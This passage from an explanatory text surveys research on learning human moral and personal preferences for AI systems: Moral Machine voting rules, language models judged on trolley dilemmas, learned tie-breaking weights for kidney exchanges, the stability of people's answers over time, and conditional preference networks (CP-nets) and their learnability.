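The researchers tried such rules on the Moral Machine data. They fitted one Plackett–Luce model to each of 197 countries, since 13 answers are too few to model an individual accurately. They then created 100 decisions on which the countries disagreed strongly, and used each country's model to approve its favourite of 100 options. For comparison, they trained a single model on equal numbers of answers from every country. This combined model did little to blend the countries' views, choosing the same option as a simple count of approvals in 84% of the decisions. The proportional rules spread satisfaction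 much more evenly.

This kind of fairness may not suit accidents, because of two pedestrians in identical situations, one could be hit and the other spared depending on whose turn it was to decide. Sharing decisions this way seems easier to defend for budgets or elections, where the same people gain on one occasion and lose on another.

### Language models and the same dilemmas

Language models learn about moral preferences from text, and researchers now use the Moral Machine to test what they have learned. In 2024, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* reported that most of the 19 models it tested, in over 100 languages, did not match human preferences closely. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. He described each configuration by nine numbers, one for each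 preference that Awad and colleagues had measured, and calculated its distance from the human average. Larger models were closer, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%, so halving it would take a model roughly 1,000 times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller ones.

Takemoto notes that the target is an average of mostly Western preferences, not a universal moral standard. The is–ought objection applies here because respondents on average favour executives over homeless people, and a model with a distance of zero would do the same. A shorter distance means that a model imitates human preferences more closely, which may make it worse in some respects.

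A language model's answers depend on more than what it has absorbed about human opinion. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes an attempt to train agents on preferences specified in advance and then compare their answers with those of the Moral Machine's visitors. At first the models often refused to answer, because their developers had trained them to avoid such questions. This safety training may also have shaped the answers they did give.

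Those answers can also be unstable. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that had to save either five young people or six old ones. Without any added text, it saved the larger group. It saved the young in five of eight trials when researchers added text favouring the young, and in six of eight when the text favoured the old. A developer who tried to correct the model's preference for the young by arguing for the old could therefore strengthen it. People's answers to moral dilemmas can shift too, so a single session of 13 clicks may not be a reliable record of someone's values.

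## Kidney allocation: learning which patients people would put first

The Moral Machine's cars are hypothetical, but computers already help decide who gets a kidney. Many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade donors. If Farah's husband can give to George, and George's sister can give to Farah, both patients get a transplant. Loops of three or four pairs also work. Surgeons do all the operations in a loop at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Finding the loops that help the most patients is NP-hard when a loop can contain three or more pairs, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms.

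The moral choice arises when different trades would lead to the same number of transplants. Suppose Farah has blood type A and her husband type B, while George and Hana both have type B and donors with type A. Farah's pair can trade with George's or Hana's, but not both. Either way, two patients get kidneys, and either George or Hana goes without. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that the standard algorithm may pick either, depending on details of the software. Most exchanges also give some transplants extra weight, but a committee sets these weights, often by an opaque process. Freedman and colleagues tried learning the weights from members of the public.

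### Deciding what may count

The researchers first asked 100 online participants to name four patient features that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Health problems linked to behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 and 5, and other health problems had 44 and 9. Dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5. The researchers dropped every feature with more mentions against than in favour, including race, and used the top three in the next survey.

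This step checks against a stated principle before any learning begins. It is also more thorough than removing a feature from a finished data set. The manager in the earlier example saw job applicants' names when she compared them, so her choices would reflect the names even if a programmer then deleted them. A model could still learn to penalise something associated with a foreign name, such as a degree from abroad. Freedman and colleagues' later participants never learned a patient's race, so their choices couldn't depend on it.

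The public chose which patient features to leave out, a choice the Moral Machine's designers made themselves. The is–ought objection still applies to a count of opinions, and the count was rough. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more people to mention it, and people could name only what occurred to them. Criminal record had 9 mentions in favour and 4 against, but more people might have accepted it if asked directly. The filter also misses features that stand in for excluded ones. If heavy drinking is more common in one social group, a rule that gives heavy drinkers lower priority disadvantages that group.

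### From comparisons to tie-breaks

The researchers gave each of the three features two values, making eight kinds of patient: age 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. A new group of 289 people chose who should get the kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs. The researchers then fitted one Bradley–Terry weight to each kind of patient.

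| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | No | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | In remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | No | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | In remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The top-weighted patient has about four times the weight of the next, so people would pick the first over the second about 81% of the time (1/1.236).

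Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties, because they hadn't asked participants whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. Their algorithm first treats all patients equally and finds the largest number who can get a kidney. Among the solutions that help that many patients, it then picks the one with the highest total weight. If George is 30, Hana is 70 and they are otherwise alike, George gets the kidney, as long as choosing him doesn't reduce the number of transplants.

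The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with half of all matches falling through, as often happens in practice. The algorithm found a match for about 62% of pairs with or without the weights. Every kind of patient had roughly that chance without the weights, but adding them meant that patients at the top of the table got a match nearly twice as often as patients at the bottom.

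Almost all of the change was in pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Type O patients can receive kidneys only from type O donors, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms.

The simulated matches barely changed when the researchers replaced the weights with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, in the same order. An exchange that uses this method therefore needs to rank the patients correctly, but the exact sizes of the weights hardly affect who is matched.

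### The same question on different days

Freedman and colleagues' participants judged each pair once. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice every time, with the patients and features in a new order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. This was one of the hard cases:

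| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

People chose Patient A 53% of the time. In three easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In this case and two other hard ones, they gave the other answer 12% to 14% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would give their less common answer about 41% of the time, so the answers were far from random. But if a person gives her less common answer 14% of the time, her answers on any two occasions will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Only 5 of the 52 people answered each of the six cases the same way every time.

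The best predictor of whether a person changed their answer was how close the two patients' scores were in a model of that person's choices. This is a problem for anyone fitting a model, because close calls also reveal the most about how a person trades one feature off against another. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since in the hard cases people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain them either, since the patients in one of the easy cases also differed in all five features.

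Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, and checked how often two of these models would pick the same patient across all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they did the same for an imaginary person who always follows a fixed list of rules.

| Models compared | Agreement, smaller study | Agreement, larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
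| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| Imaginary person with fixed rules, different sessions | 88% | 89% |

Even the imaginary person's models disagree on more than a tenth of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. This noise accounts for over half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions, and the rest suggests that people decide differently on different days. Models of the same person from different days agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of different people. This gap probably understates how distinct people are, because the models compared between people used all of each person's sessions and were therefore less noisy.

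A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Carelessness alone would make any two sessions differ by about the same amount, so some people's way of deciding must have changed over time. For the people who changed most, the models' prediction errors grew over time and were 5–16% higher than for stable people.

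Some participants took fewer features into account as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what matters to them, or they may have got bored. A developer would want to follow the first change and ignore the second, but the recorded choices can look the same. Asking people to explain their answers would help, and so would showing them their earlier and later answers and asking which they stand by.

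### Letting the program choose the questions

Sixty comparisons are a lot to ask of anyone, let alone ten times over. Active learning tries to get by with fewer by choosing each question in the light of the answers so far. One method asks about the pair that the current model finds closest to a tie. Another, the Bayesian method, keeps a whole range of models that fit the answers so far and picks the question with the highest value of

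information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction).

H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose two models are equally plausible. If one gives patient A a 95% chance of being chosen and the other gives A 5%, the average is 50%, and the question is worth 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, because the answer will largely settle which model is right. If both models give A a 50% chance, the question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the answer won't help the program tell which model is right.

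In their 2024 paper on moral preferences, Keswani and colleagues point out that active learning assumes that the person's preferences are stable, that the program uses the right class of model, and that the answers are not too noisy. They tested both methods on simulated people, most of whom scored patients with a weighted sum of features, and compared the results with those from asking up to 50 random questions.

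| Assumption | How the simulated people broke it | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | Changed their weights once, after 10 to 30 questions | With 5 features, the Bayesian method often pulled ahead again within 20 questions. With 10 features and a late change, both methods often did no better, or worse |
| Right class of model | Used if–then rules instead of a weighted sum | Slightly better with many features, no better or worse with few |
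| Right class of model | Let the importance of one feature depend on another | Better only if there were few such links |
| Right class of model | Used features that the program couldn't see | Advantage shrank as more features were missing |
| Limited noise | Made random slips when answering | Bayesian method stayed ahead even with heavy noise |
| Limited noise | Had weights that wobbled from question to question | Almost no advantage |

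When preferences change, active learning works less well because it chooses new questions based on old answers that no longer hold. Random questions avoid this problem, although the old answers still distort the fitted model.

Real people seem to break several of these assumptions at once. Their inconsistency on close decisions resembles the random slips, which the Bayesian method handles well. The drift in their answers between sessions looks more like a change in the weights, which the method handles badly when there are many features. A survey designer could guard against these problems by including some randomly chosen questions and repeating a few early ones to see whether the answers have changed.

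Another way to ask fewer questions is to let people say they can't decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons for indecision. A person may be indifferent, because nothing she cares about separates the two patients, or torn, because she has strong reasons to choose each one. If she is forced to choose, the model treats her answer as an ordinary preference in either case. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately, even when people didn't specify which kind it was.

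### How people say they decide

The simulations don't show which class of model suits real people. To find out, in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans from the general public. Each participant talked through three comparisons, including a version of the hard case above. In that case, 12 of the 20 chose patient A.

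People reached the same answer in different ways. One person chose patient A because A had waited longer, after deciding that the other differences cancelled out. Another reasoned that ten more years would let a dependent child grow up before losing a parent. A third chose B only because B would live longer. Some people gave each patient a point for every advantage and compared the totals, sometimes giving more weight to the features they cared about most.

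Half of the participants applied thresholds to the numbers or transformed them in some other way. Several considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one explained that the suffering is enormous whether one or two children lose a parent. Others counted waiting time only after about five years, when they thought the danger of dying on dialysis became serious. Two said that dependents matter only if the dependents or the patient are young. A weighted sum can't represent these rules, because it gives each extra dependent or year the same value in every case.

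People also gave different reasons for counting the same feature. Some held past drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they thought the patient was to blame for the illness. A fitted model would give past drinking the same negative weight for both groups. But if doctors showed that former drinkers look after their kidneys as well as anyone else, only the second group would still have a reason to count it against them.

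Four people changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but then began to weigh them as a sign of quality of life. An ordinary survey would have recorded this person's choice but not the earlier statement. If the interviewers had first removed the features each person ruled out, as Freedman and colleagues did for a whole group, they would have enforced this person's stated principle but missed the reason for revising it.

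### Models that follow the reasoning

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model with room for such rules of thumb. It works in two stages. It first edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into yes or no, and then adds up the results and compares the patients:

P(A over B) = σ( Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(bᵢ) ).

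Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the patients' values for feature i, hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If every hᵢ is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear model. If someone cares only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, the program can learn h(0) = 0 and h(1) = h(2) = 1, which no straight line fits. The rule for one feature can also depend on the value of another.

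Cousins and colleagues derived this form from simple assumptions about choices, including that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference, and that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C. In the Bradley–Terry model, for instance, someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time will choose A over C 88% of the time. These assumptions rule out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Real people sometimes produce such cycles, so the model describes a somewhat idealised decision-maker.

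The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, and to five simulated people who followed rules of thumb like those in the interviews. They tested the models on comparisons held back from training.

| Model | Accuracy, smaller study | Accuracy, larger study | Accuracy, simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
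| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |

On real people's answers, the two-stage model clearly beat a decision tree but was no more than a point better than the linear model. It clearly beat the linear model only on the simulated people, whom the researchers had designed to use thresholds and similar rules. This may be because real people's answers vary too much for any model to do much better than 90%, or because a weighted sum approximates rules of thumb well enough on most random pairs, even if nobody reasons by adding up weights.

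The stronger case for the two-stage model is that people can read it. For one participant, it showed that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, that past crimes hardly counted, and that years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The linear model captured neither the threshold at one dependent nor the interaction between dependents and years of life gained. The participant could read such a description and object to it, which is harder with a neural network. The researchers checked that the model recovered the rules of simulated people but left tests with real users for later work, so it is still unknown whether people would recognise themselves in these descriptions.

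### Using the weights in a real exchange

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their own weights. Their participants were online workers who may not represent the public, and a real exchange needs to distinguish more than two ages. Whoever sets priorities should also hear from doctors about, for example, the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, and patients, donors and hospital staff would need a say too. But an exchange that rejects learned weights still has to break ties, and using a committee's unexplained weights or the software's arbitrary choice is not obviously fairer.

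Inconsistent answers do less harm here than in a model of one person, because random slips largely cancel out across 289 participants and only the order of the patients matters. No plausible amount of inconsistency would reverse the top and bottom of the table, where one kind of patient won 94% of comparisons and the other 6%. The order in the middle is less certain. The weights of 0.036 and 0.024 imply a preference of only about 60–40 for a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission over a 70-year-old who rarely drank and has the same illness. An exchange could treat such patients as equals and choose by waiting time or by lot. Boerstler and colleagues advise against basing important policies on surveys that never test whether answers change, so an exchange should at least repeat the hard questions on another day.

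Thirteen of the 20 people interviewed thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and one liked that they would not have to feel guilty about the result. But 17 urged caution and wanted substantial human oversight, and many wanted a person to make the final decision. Doctors can't check every possible set of trades by hand, but people can review the list of features, the order of the patients and the simulated results before an exchange adopts them.

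Reviewing the results matters because choices between two patients can't show what someone thinks of the rule as a whole. Flanigan and Si proved that some priorities can be impossible to detect from such choices, because what they require in one case depends on what happens in the others. Keeping harms in proportion across groups is a natural example. A participant might choose the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old every time and still think that older patients should keep a reasonable chance of a transplant. In Freedman and colleagues' simulation, the least favoured patients were matched only about half as often as the most favoured, but nobody asked the 289 participants whether they would accept that.

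## Choosing a meal: learning preferences that depend on other choices

Ivan likes red wine with meat and white wine with fish. This is the standard example of a conditional preference, in which the best value of one feature depends on the value of another. The voting system for cars and the linear models of kidney choices can't represent conditional preferences, because they give each feature its own score and add the scores.

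To see why, suppose the utility of a meal is f(dish) + g(wine). Ivan prefers red wine with meat, so

f(meat) + g(red) > f(meat) + g(white), and therefore g(red) > g(white).

He prefers white wine with fish, so

f(fish) + g(white) > f(fish) + g(red), and therefore g(white) > g(red).

No function g can satisfy both. Ivan's preferences may still have a utility function, since he could number the four meals from worst to best, but those numbers can't be split into a score for the dish and a score for the wine. Moral preferences can have the same form. In the kidney studies, one participant considered potential years of life gained only for patients without dependents.

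### Two simpler assumptions

A learner could avoid the problem by assuming nothing and learning the order of whole objects, but that takes too many comparisons. The flats with four yes-or-no features came in 16 kinds. Each comparison has two possible answers, so even a well-chosen one is guaranteed to rule out no more than half of the remaining rankings, which sets a minimum on the number of comparisons needed.

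| Assumption | Possible rankings of the 16 flats, without ties | Comparisons needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 2 × 10¹³ | 45 |
| Additive: each feature has a score, and the scores add up | 5,376 | 13 |
| Lexicographic: the most important feature decides, and the next one breaks ties | 384 | 9 |

With ten features there are 1,024 kinds of flat, and a learner that assumes nothing needs almost 8,800 comparisons.

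The lexicographic assumption fails when people trade off features, as the recipe rules illustrated. An additive utility function can represent such trade-offs by adding up a score for each feature. If a balcony scores 3 and a lift and parking score 2 each, the balcony beats either of the others alone but loses to both together. Market researchers estimate such scores by conjoint analysis, in which they show people products with different combinations of features and record which ones they choose.

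Additive utilities can't represent Ivan's preferences. Suppose half of his recorded wine choices were with meat and half with fish. The best-fitting scores for red and white would then be equal, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that he doesn't care which wine he drinks. If 80% of the choices were with meat, the model would predict that he picks red 80% of the time, even with fish.

One solution is to score some features together, for example with f(dish) + h(dish, wine). In *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, Bigot, Fargier and colleagues give an efficient way to learn such functions when the number of features each term combines has a known limit. Researchers have also extended lexicographic models so that the preferred wine can depend on the dish. CP-nets (conditional preference networks) don't need numerical scores or a complete order of importance.

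### What a CP-net is

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues set out the model in *CP-nets* (2004). A CP-net has three parts:

- a set of features, each with a finite list of possible values
- for each feature, its parents, which are the other features that can affect the person's preference over its values
- for each feature, a preference table with one row for every combination of its parents' values, where each row ranks the feature's own values.

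In a drawing of the network, an arrow runs from each parent to the feature that depends on it. If Ivan prefers meat to fish, his network has one arrow, from dish to wine, and three rows.

| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Dish | None | Meat over fish |
| Wine | The dish is meat | Red over white |
| Wine | The dish is fish | White over red |

Each row applies "all else being equal". Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He didn't mean that any round table beats any square one, only that it beats a square table of similar height, wood and price. In symbols, suppose a row ranks value x above value x′ when the parents have the values u. Then

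(x, u, y) ≻ (x′, u, y)

for every combination y of values of the remaining features.

A worsening change replaces one feature's value with a lower-ranked one from the row that applies and keeps all other features the same. The network ranks one outcome above another exactly when a chain of worsening changes leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects two outcomes in either direction, the network leaves them unranked, so its ranking is a partial order.

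For Ivan, a single chain runs through all four meals:

meat with red → meat with white → fish with white → fish with red.

The first step changes the wine, the second changes the dish, and the third changes the wine again, so three rows are enough to rank all six pairs of meals.

The second step puts meat with the wrong wine above fish with the right one, even though Ivan never said that the dish matters more than the wine. This follows from his preference for meat over fish all else being equal, which applies when both come with white wine. In any CP-net, violating a parent's preference is worse than violating its child's.

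If Ivan would rather have fish than meat with white wine, his choice of dish also depends on the wine, and the arrows form a loop. The loop is harmless if he prefers meat with red wine, because both well-matched meals then beat both mismatched ones, though the two well-matched meals stay unranked against each other. If his dish preferences were reversed, so that he preferred fish with red wine and meat with white, the four meals would form a cycle, with each one better than the next. Boutilier and colleagues proved that a network without loops always agrees with at least one complete ranking, and most research covers only such networks.

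The proof assumes that every row ranks its values without ties. Suppose Ivan doesn't mind whether he eats meat or fish, as long as the wine matches. In the network, meat with red then beats meat with white, which ties with fish with white. Fish with white beats fish with red, which ties with meat with red. This makes meat with red better than itself, so no ranking fits. Representing Ivan's preferences requires a network with a loop, or a single feature that combines dish and wine.

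If the meal also includes a dessert and Ivan always prefers cake to fruit, there are 8 possible meals, and the network ranks 22 of the 28 pairs. In each of the other six, the meal with the better combination of dish and wine comes with fruit, and the other comes with cake. The network can't rank these pairs because it doesn't record how much cake matters compared with the rest of the meal. This makes CP-nets a poor fit for choosing between two kidney patients, each with several advantages over the other. They work better when someone is choosing the features, as when ordering a meal or configuring a car.

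### Finding the best outcome

To find the best meal, we start with the features that have no parents and set each to its preferred value. We then follow the arrows, setting each later feature to its preferred value given the choices already made. For Ivan, the result is meat, red wine and cake. If the kitchen has run out of meat, we fix the dish as fish, and the same procedure gives white wine and cake.

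The procedure takes one step per feature, so ten yes-or-no features take ten steps even though they allow 1,024 outcomes. If each feature has at most two parents, the network's tables have at most 35 rows in total, while a full list of pairwise comparisons would have 523,776 entries.

Boutilier and colleagues describe software that uses this method to display medical records. A physician's CP-net sets which scans and notes to show together. When a reader opens or hides an item, the software keeps that choice fixed and finds the best arrangement of everything else.

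Comparing two outcomes can be much harder than finding the best one, because a computer may have to search for a long chain of changes. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, note that this comparison is NP-hard in general, even without loops. It is easy when the two outcomes differ in only one feature, because a single row gives the answer.

### Learning a network by hand

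A waiter who wants to learn a guest's network can ask about pairs of meals that differ in one feature. Researchers call such a pair a swap. The table shows the answers of Ivan and another guest, Julia.

| Question | Ivan | Julia |
|---|---|---|
| 1. With meat, red or white wine? | Red | Red |
| 2. With fish, red or white wine? | White | Red |
| 3. With white wine, meat or fish? | Meat | Meat |
| 4. With red wine, meat or fish? | Not needed | Meat |

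Ivan's first two answers differ although only the dish changed, so the dish must be a parent of the wine. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, call two such swaps a conflict pair. One feature is a parent of another exactly when a conflict pair exists. If the network has no loops, the wine can't also be a parent of the dish, so Ivan's third answer must hold for red wine too, and three questions are enough.

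Julia's first two answers agree, so her choice of wine doesn't depend on the dish. Her choice of dish could still depend on the wine, and the waiter needs the fourth question to rule this out. Her network is simpler than Ivan's but takes one more question to learn, because the waiter has to check that neither dependence exists.

As a fifth question, the waiter could ask Julia to choose between meat with white wine and fish with red. Her network doesn't rank this pair and has no row that could store either answer. Ivan's choice already follows from the first three answers.

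### How many comparisons a learner needs

In passive learning, the learner must find a network that fits the examples it receives, while in active learning it chooses the questions. Chevaleyre, Koriche and colleagues studied both for CP-nets in *Learning Ordinal Preferences on Multiattribute Domains* (2010). Fitting an example can mean that the network implies it, or only that the network doesn't contradict it. Lang and Mengin analysed three versions of this requirement for the simplest networks, in which no feature has a parent, in *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2009).

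The difficulty depends mainly on how many parents a feature may have. A common measure is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which the networks can produce every possible pattern of answers. The number of random examples needed for an approximately correct network grows in proportion to it. Chevaleyre and colleagues estimated how fast the VC dimension grows with the number of features, and Alanazi and colleagues later found exact values and lower bounds. Their formulas give these figures for ten yes-or-no features:

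| Parents allowed per feature | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| At most two | At least 35 |
| Any number, without loops | 1,023 |

Any class of consistent preferences over 1,024 outcomes has a VC dimension of at most 1,023. By this measure, CP-nets with unlimited parents are as hard to learn as arbitrary rankings, so the structure helps only if each feature depends on few others.

If there is a fixed limit on how many parents a feature can have, passive learning from random swaps is efficient. Alanazi and colleagues credit this result to Yannis Dimopoulos and colleagues, who also showed that even checking whether a given network agrees with the data can be NP-hard if the two outcomes in an example may differ in two features.

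Finding the exact network is harder. Koriche and Zanuttini considered a learner that proposes a network and receives a counterexample whenever the proposal is wrong. They proved that this learner can't efficiently learn networks without loops from counterexamples alone, even if every counterexample is a swap. In their proof, one feature depends on a small, unknown set of the others, and the preference flips only when all the features in that set have the value "yes". If the set contains 10 of 1,024 features, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets. An unhelpful user can answer any proposed network of manageable size with a counterexample that rules out few or none of these sets.

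Adding direct questions solves the problem. In Koriche and Zanuttini's example, a robot picks its owner's evening clothes from six kinds of item. One evening she swaps the white shirt for a red one, so the robot learns that she prefers red. On a later evening, when the black trousers are dirty and the robot picks white ones, she swaps a red shirt for a white one. Some other item must affect her choice of shirt, and the robot finds it by asking her about mixtures of the two outfits.

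1. It takes the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and everything else from the second, and asks which shirt she prefers. She still prefers white, so none of those three items caused the change.
2. It also takes the trousers from the first evening and asks again. Now she prefers red, so her choice of shirt depends on the trousers.

Each question halves the number of possible parents, so finding one parent among 1,000 features takes at most ten questions. The total number of questions depends mostly on the size of the person's network, and thousands of irrelevant features add few. All the questions are swaps, which people find easier to answer than comparisons between very different options.

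The method still needs a user who corrects the robot's mistakes. Alanazi and colleagues developed algorithms that use only direct questions and proved that these algorithms ask close to the fewest questions possible. But without corrections, a learner can't ignore features until a mistake reveals that they matter. If each of 1,000 yes-or-no features may have one parent, the learner can need at least 2,000 questions.

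### When people give inconsistent answers

These results mostly assume that people answer consistently. One mistaken answer can look exactly like a dependence. If Julia accidentally says "white" when the waiter asks about fish, her answers to the first two questions match Ivan's, and the waiter will draw an arrow for a dependence that doesn't exist.

If Julia slipped 14% of the time, as people did in one of the hard kidney cases, her first two answers would differ 24% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers to each question would reduce this to about 10%, and the majority of five to about 4%, provided the slips are independent.

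Alanazi and colleagues adapted their algorithm, which learns networks with at most one parent per feature, to handle missing and wrong answers under certain assumptions about how these occur. *Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* (Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that updates a network as comparisons arrive, using a statistical bound to decide when there is enough evidence to add a parent. The noise comes from individuals who differ from their group, and the algorithm learns a close approximation of the group's network. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* presents a method that asks questions and allows for contradictory answers, and reports tests on artificial and real data.

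### Learning from sales records

Real comparison data are scarce because businesses seldom store them. Shops do keep sales records, so Gimenez and Mengin, in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (2024), learn CP-nets from these. They look for the network that gives the shortest description of the sales. The description of each purchase lists only the choices the network needs to fill in the rest. In Ivan's network, "fish" is enough to describe fish with white wine, and meat with red wine needs no description.

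Suppose a restaurant has records of 100 meals and compares Ivan's network with Julia's.

| Meal | Orders | Choices to list per meal, Ivan's network | Choices to list per meal, Julia's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, red | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish, white | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Meat, white | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Fish, red | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| *Total for all orders* | 100 | 55 | 85 |

Ivan's network saves 30 choices but needs one extra row. The actual method measures everything in bits and includes the length of the network itself, which discourages needless arrows. Finding the best network is NP-complete, so Gimenez and Mengin use a search that adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time and keeps the change that helps most.

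They tested the method on a year of sales of three Renault models. A program went through each car's features in random order and tried to predict each one from those already known. Since buyers differ, they also divided each set of sales into three groups of similar cars and learned a network for each group.

| Data set | Features | Cars sold | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
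| Small | 48 | 27,088 | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| Medium | 44 | 14,786 | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| Big | 87 | 17,715 | 91.1% | 92.8% |

CP-nets were more accurate than lexicographic trees, probably because the trees require a strict order of importance. Bayesian networks, which model the probability of each combination of features, were even more accurate on the small and medium data sets. But they were up to a hundred times slower, and on the large data set they hadn't finished after 72 hours. The CP-nets never took more than 3 milliseconds per recommendation.

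High accuracy here means the networks are good at completing a half-configured car. It is weaker evidence that they capture what buyers want, since advertising, special offers and stock also affect sales. The restaurant example has a similar problem. Ivan's network ranks meat with white wine above fish with white wine, although diners ordered the fish more than three times as often. The description lengths don't reveal the conflict, because each of these meals takes one choice to describe.

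*Conditional independence and graphical models for rankings* (2026) addresses the related problem of learning a network that describes how rankings vary across a population. The method first converts each ranking into a set of variables, then applies standard techniques for Bayesian networks. Researchers can't choose the variables by how well the model fits the data, because a model with no variables treats all rankings as identical and so fits perfectly. A better criterion would weigh the information kept against the size of the model, but the paper leaves designing one to future work.

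## Measuring how far a person's preferences lie from an ethical code

CP-nets can describe ethical codes as well as tastes. Given one network for a person's preferences and another for a code's requirements, a program can count how often the two differ and use the result to decide whether to follow the person's wishes. Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable developed this method in 2017 and 2018. It uses a standard that people have written down, unlike the Moral Machine's voting system, which took its standard from visitors' choices.

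### Writing a code in the form of preferences

The idea grew out of a research agenda for groups in which people and machines make decisions together. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) asked whether such a group could treat its ethical principles like the preferences of one more member. The risk is that the other members could outvote the principles. If five of six colleagues want to eat at a restaurant that the sixth can't enter in his wheelchair, adding an ethical code as a seventh voter doesn't change the result. Greene and colleagues wanted a way of combining preferences that would never override the principles. They suggested strict prohibitions for the most basic ethical laws and ranked rules, some of them conditional, for everything else. When a plan's consequences are uncertain, they would cap the probability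 that it breaks a basic law.

They also pointed out that even a simple rule needs interpretation. "Don't lie" doesn't describe any particular sequence of words, so a machine has to work out which statements would be lies in its situation. Similarly, a CP-net with the feature "someone is harmed" ranks outcomes with harm below outcomes without, but another part of the system has to recognise which outcomes are harmful.

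Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, matched ethical theories to ways of representing them. Duty-based ethics can be written as a list of constraints, where an action is permissible if it satisfies all of them and obligatory if it is the only one that does. For utilitarianism, a designer can assign a penalty to each violation and minimise the total. CP-nets suit theories that rank actions without measuring how much better one is than another, and they allow a rule to depend on the circumstances. But they can't represent every ordering, and comparing two options may take too long for a machine in an emergency. The researchers also considered learning ethics from examples, but worried that a trained model might be unable to explain its verdicts.

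The same paper takes from the economist Amartya Sen the idea that morality involves ranking preferences as well as actions. For example, a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes ranks a non-smoker's preferences above her own. A distance measure could produce such a ranking. Someone would write a reference network, called a "moral CP-net", and other networks would rank higher the closer they are to it.

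### A procedure with two thresholds

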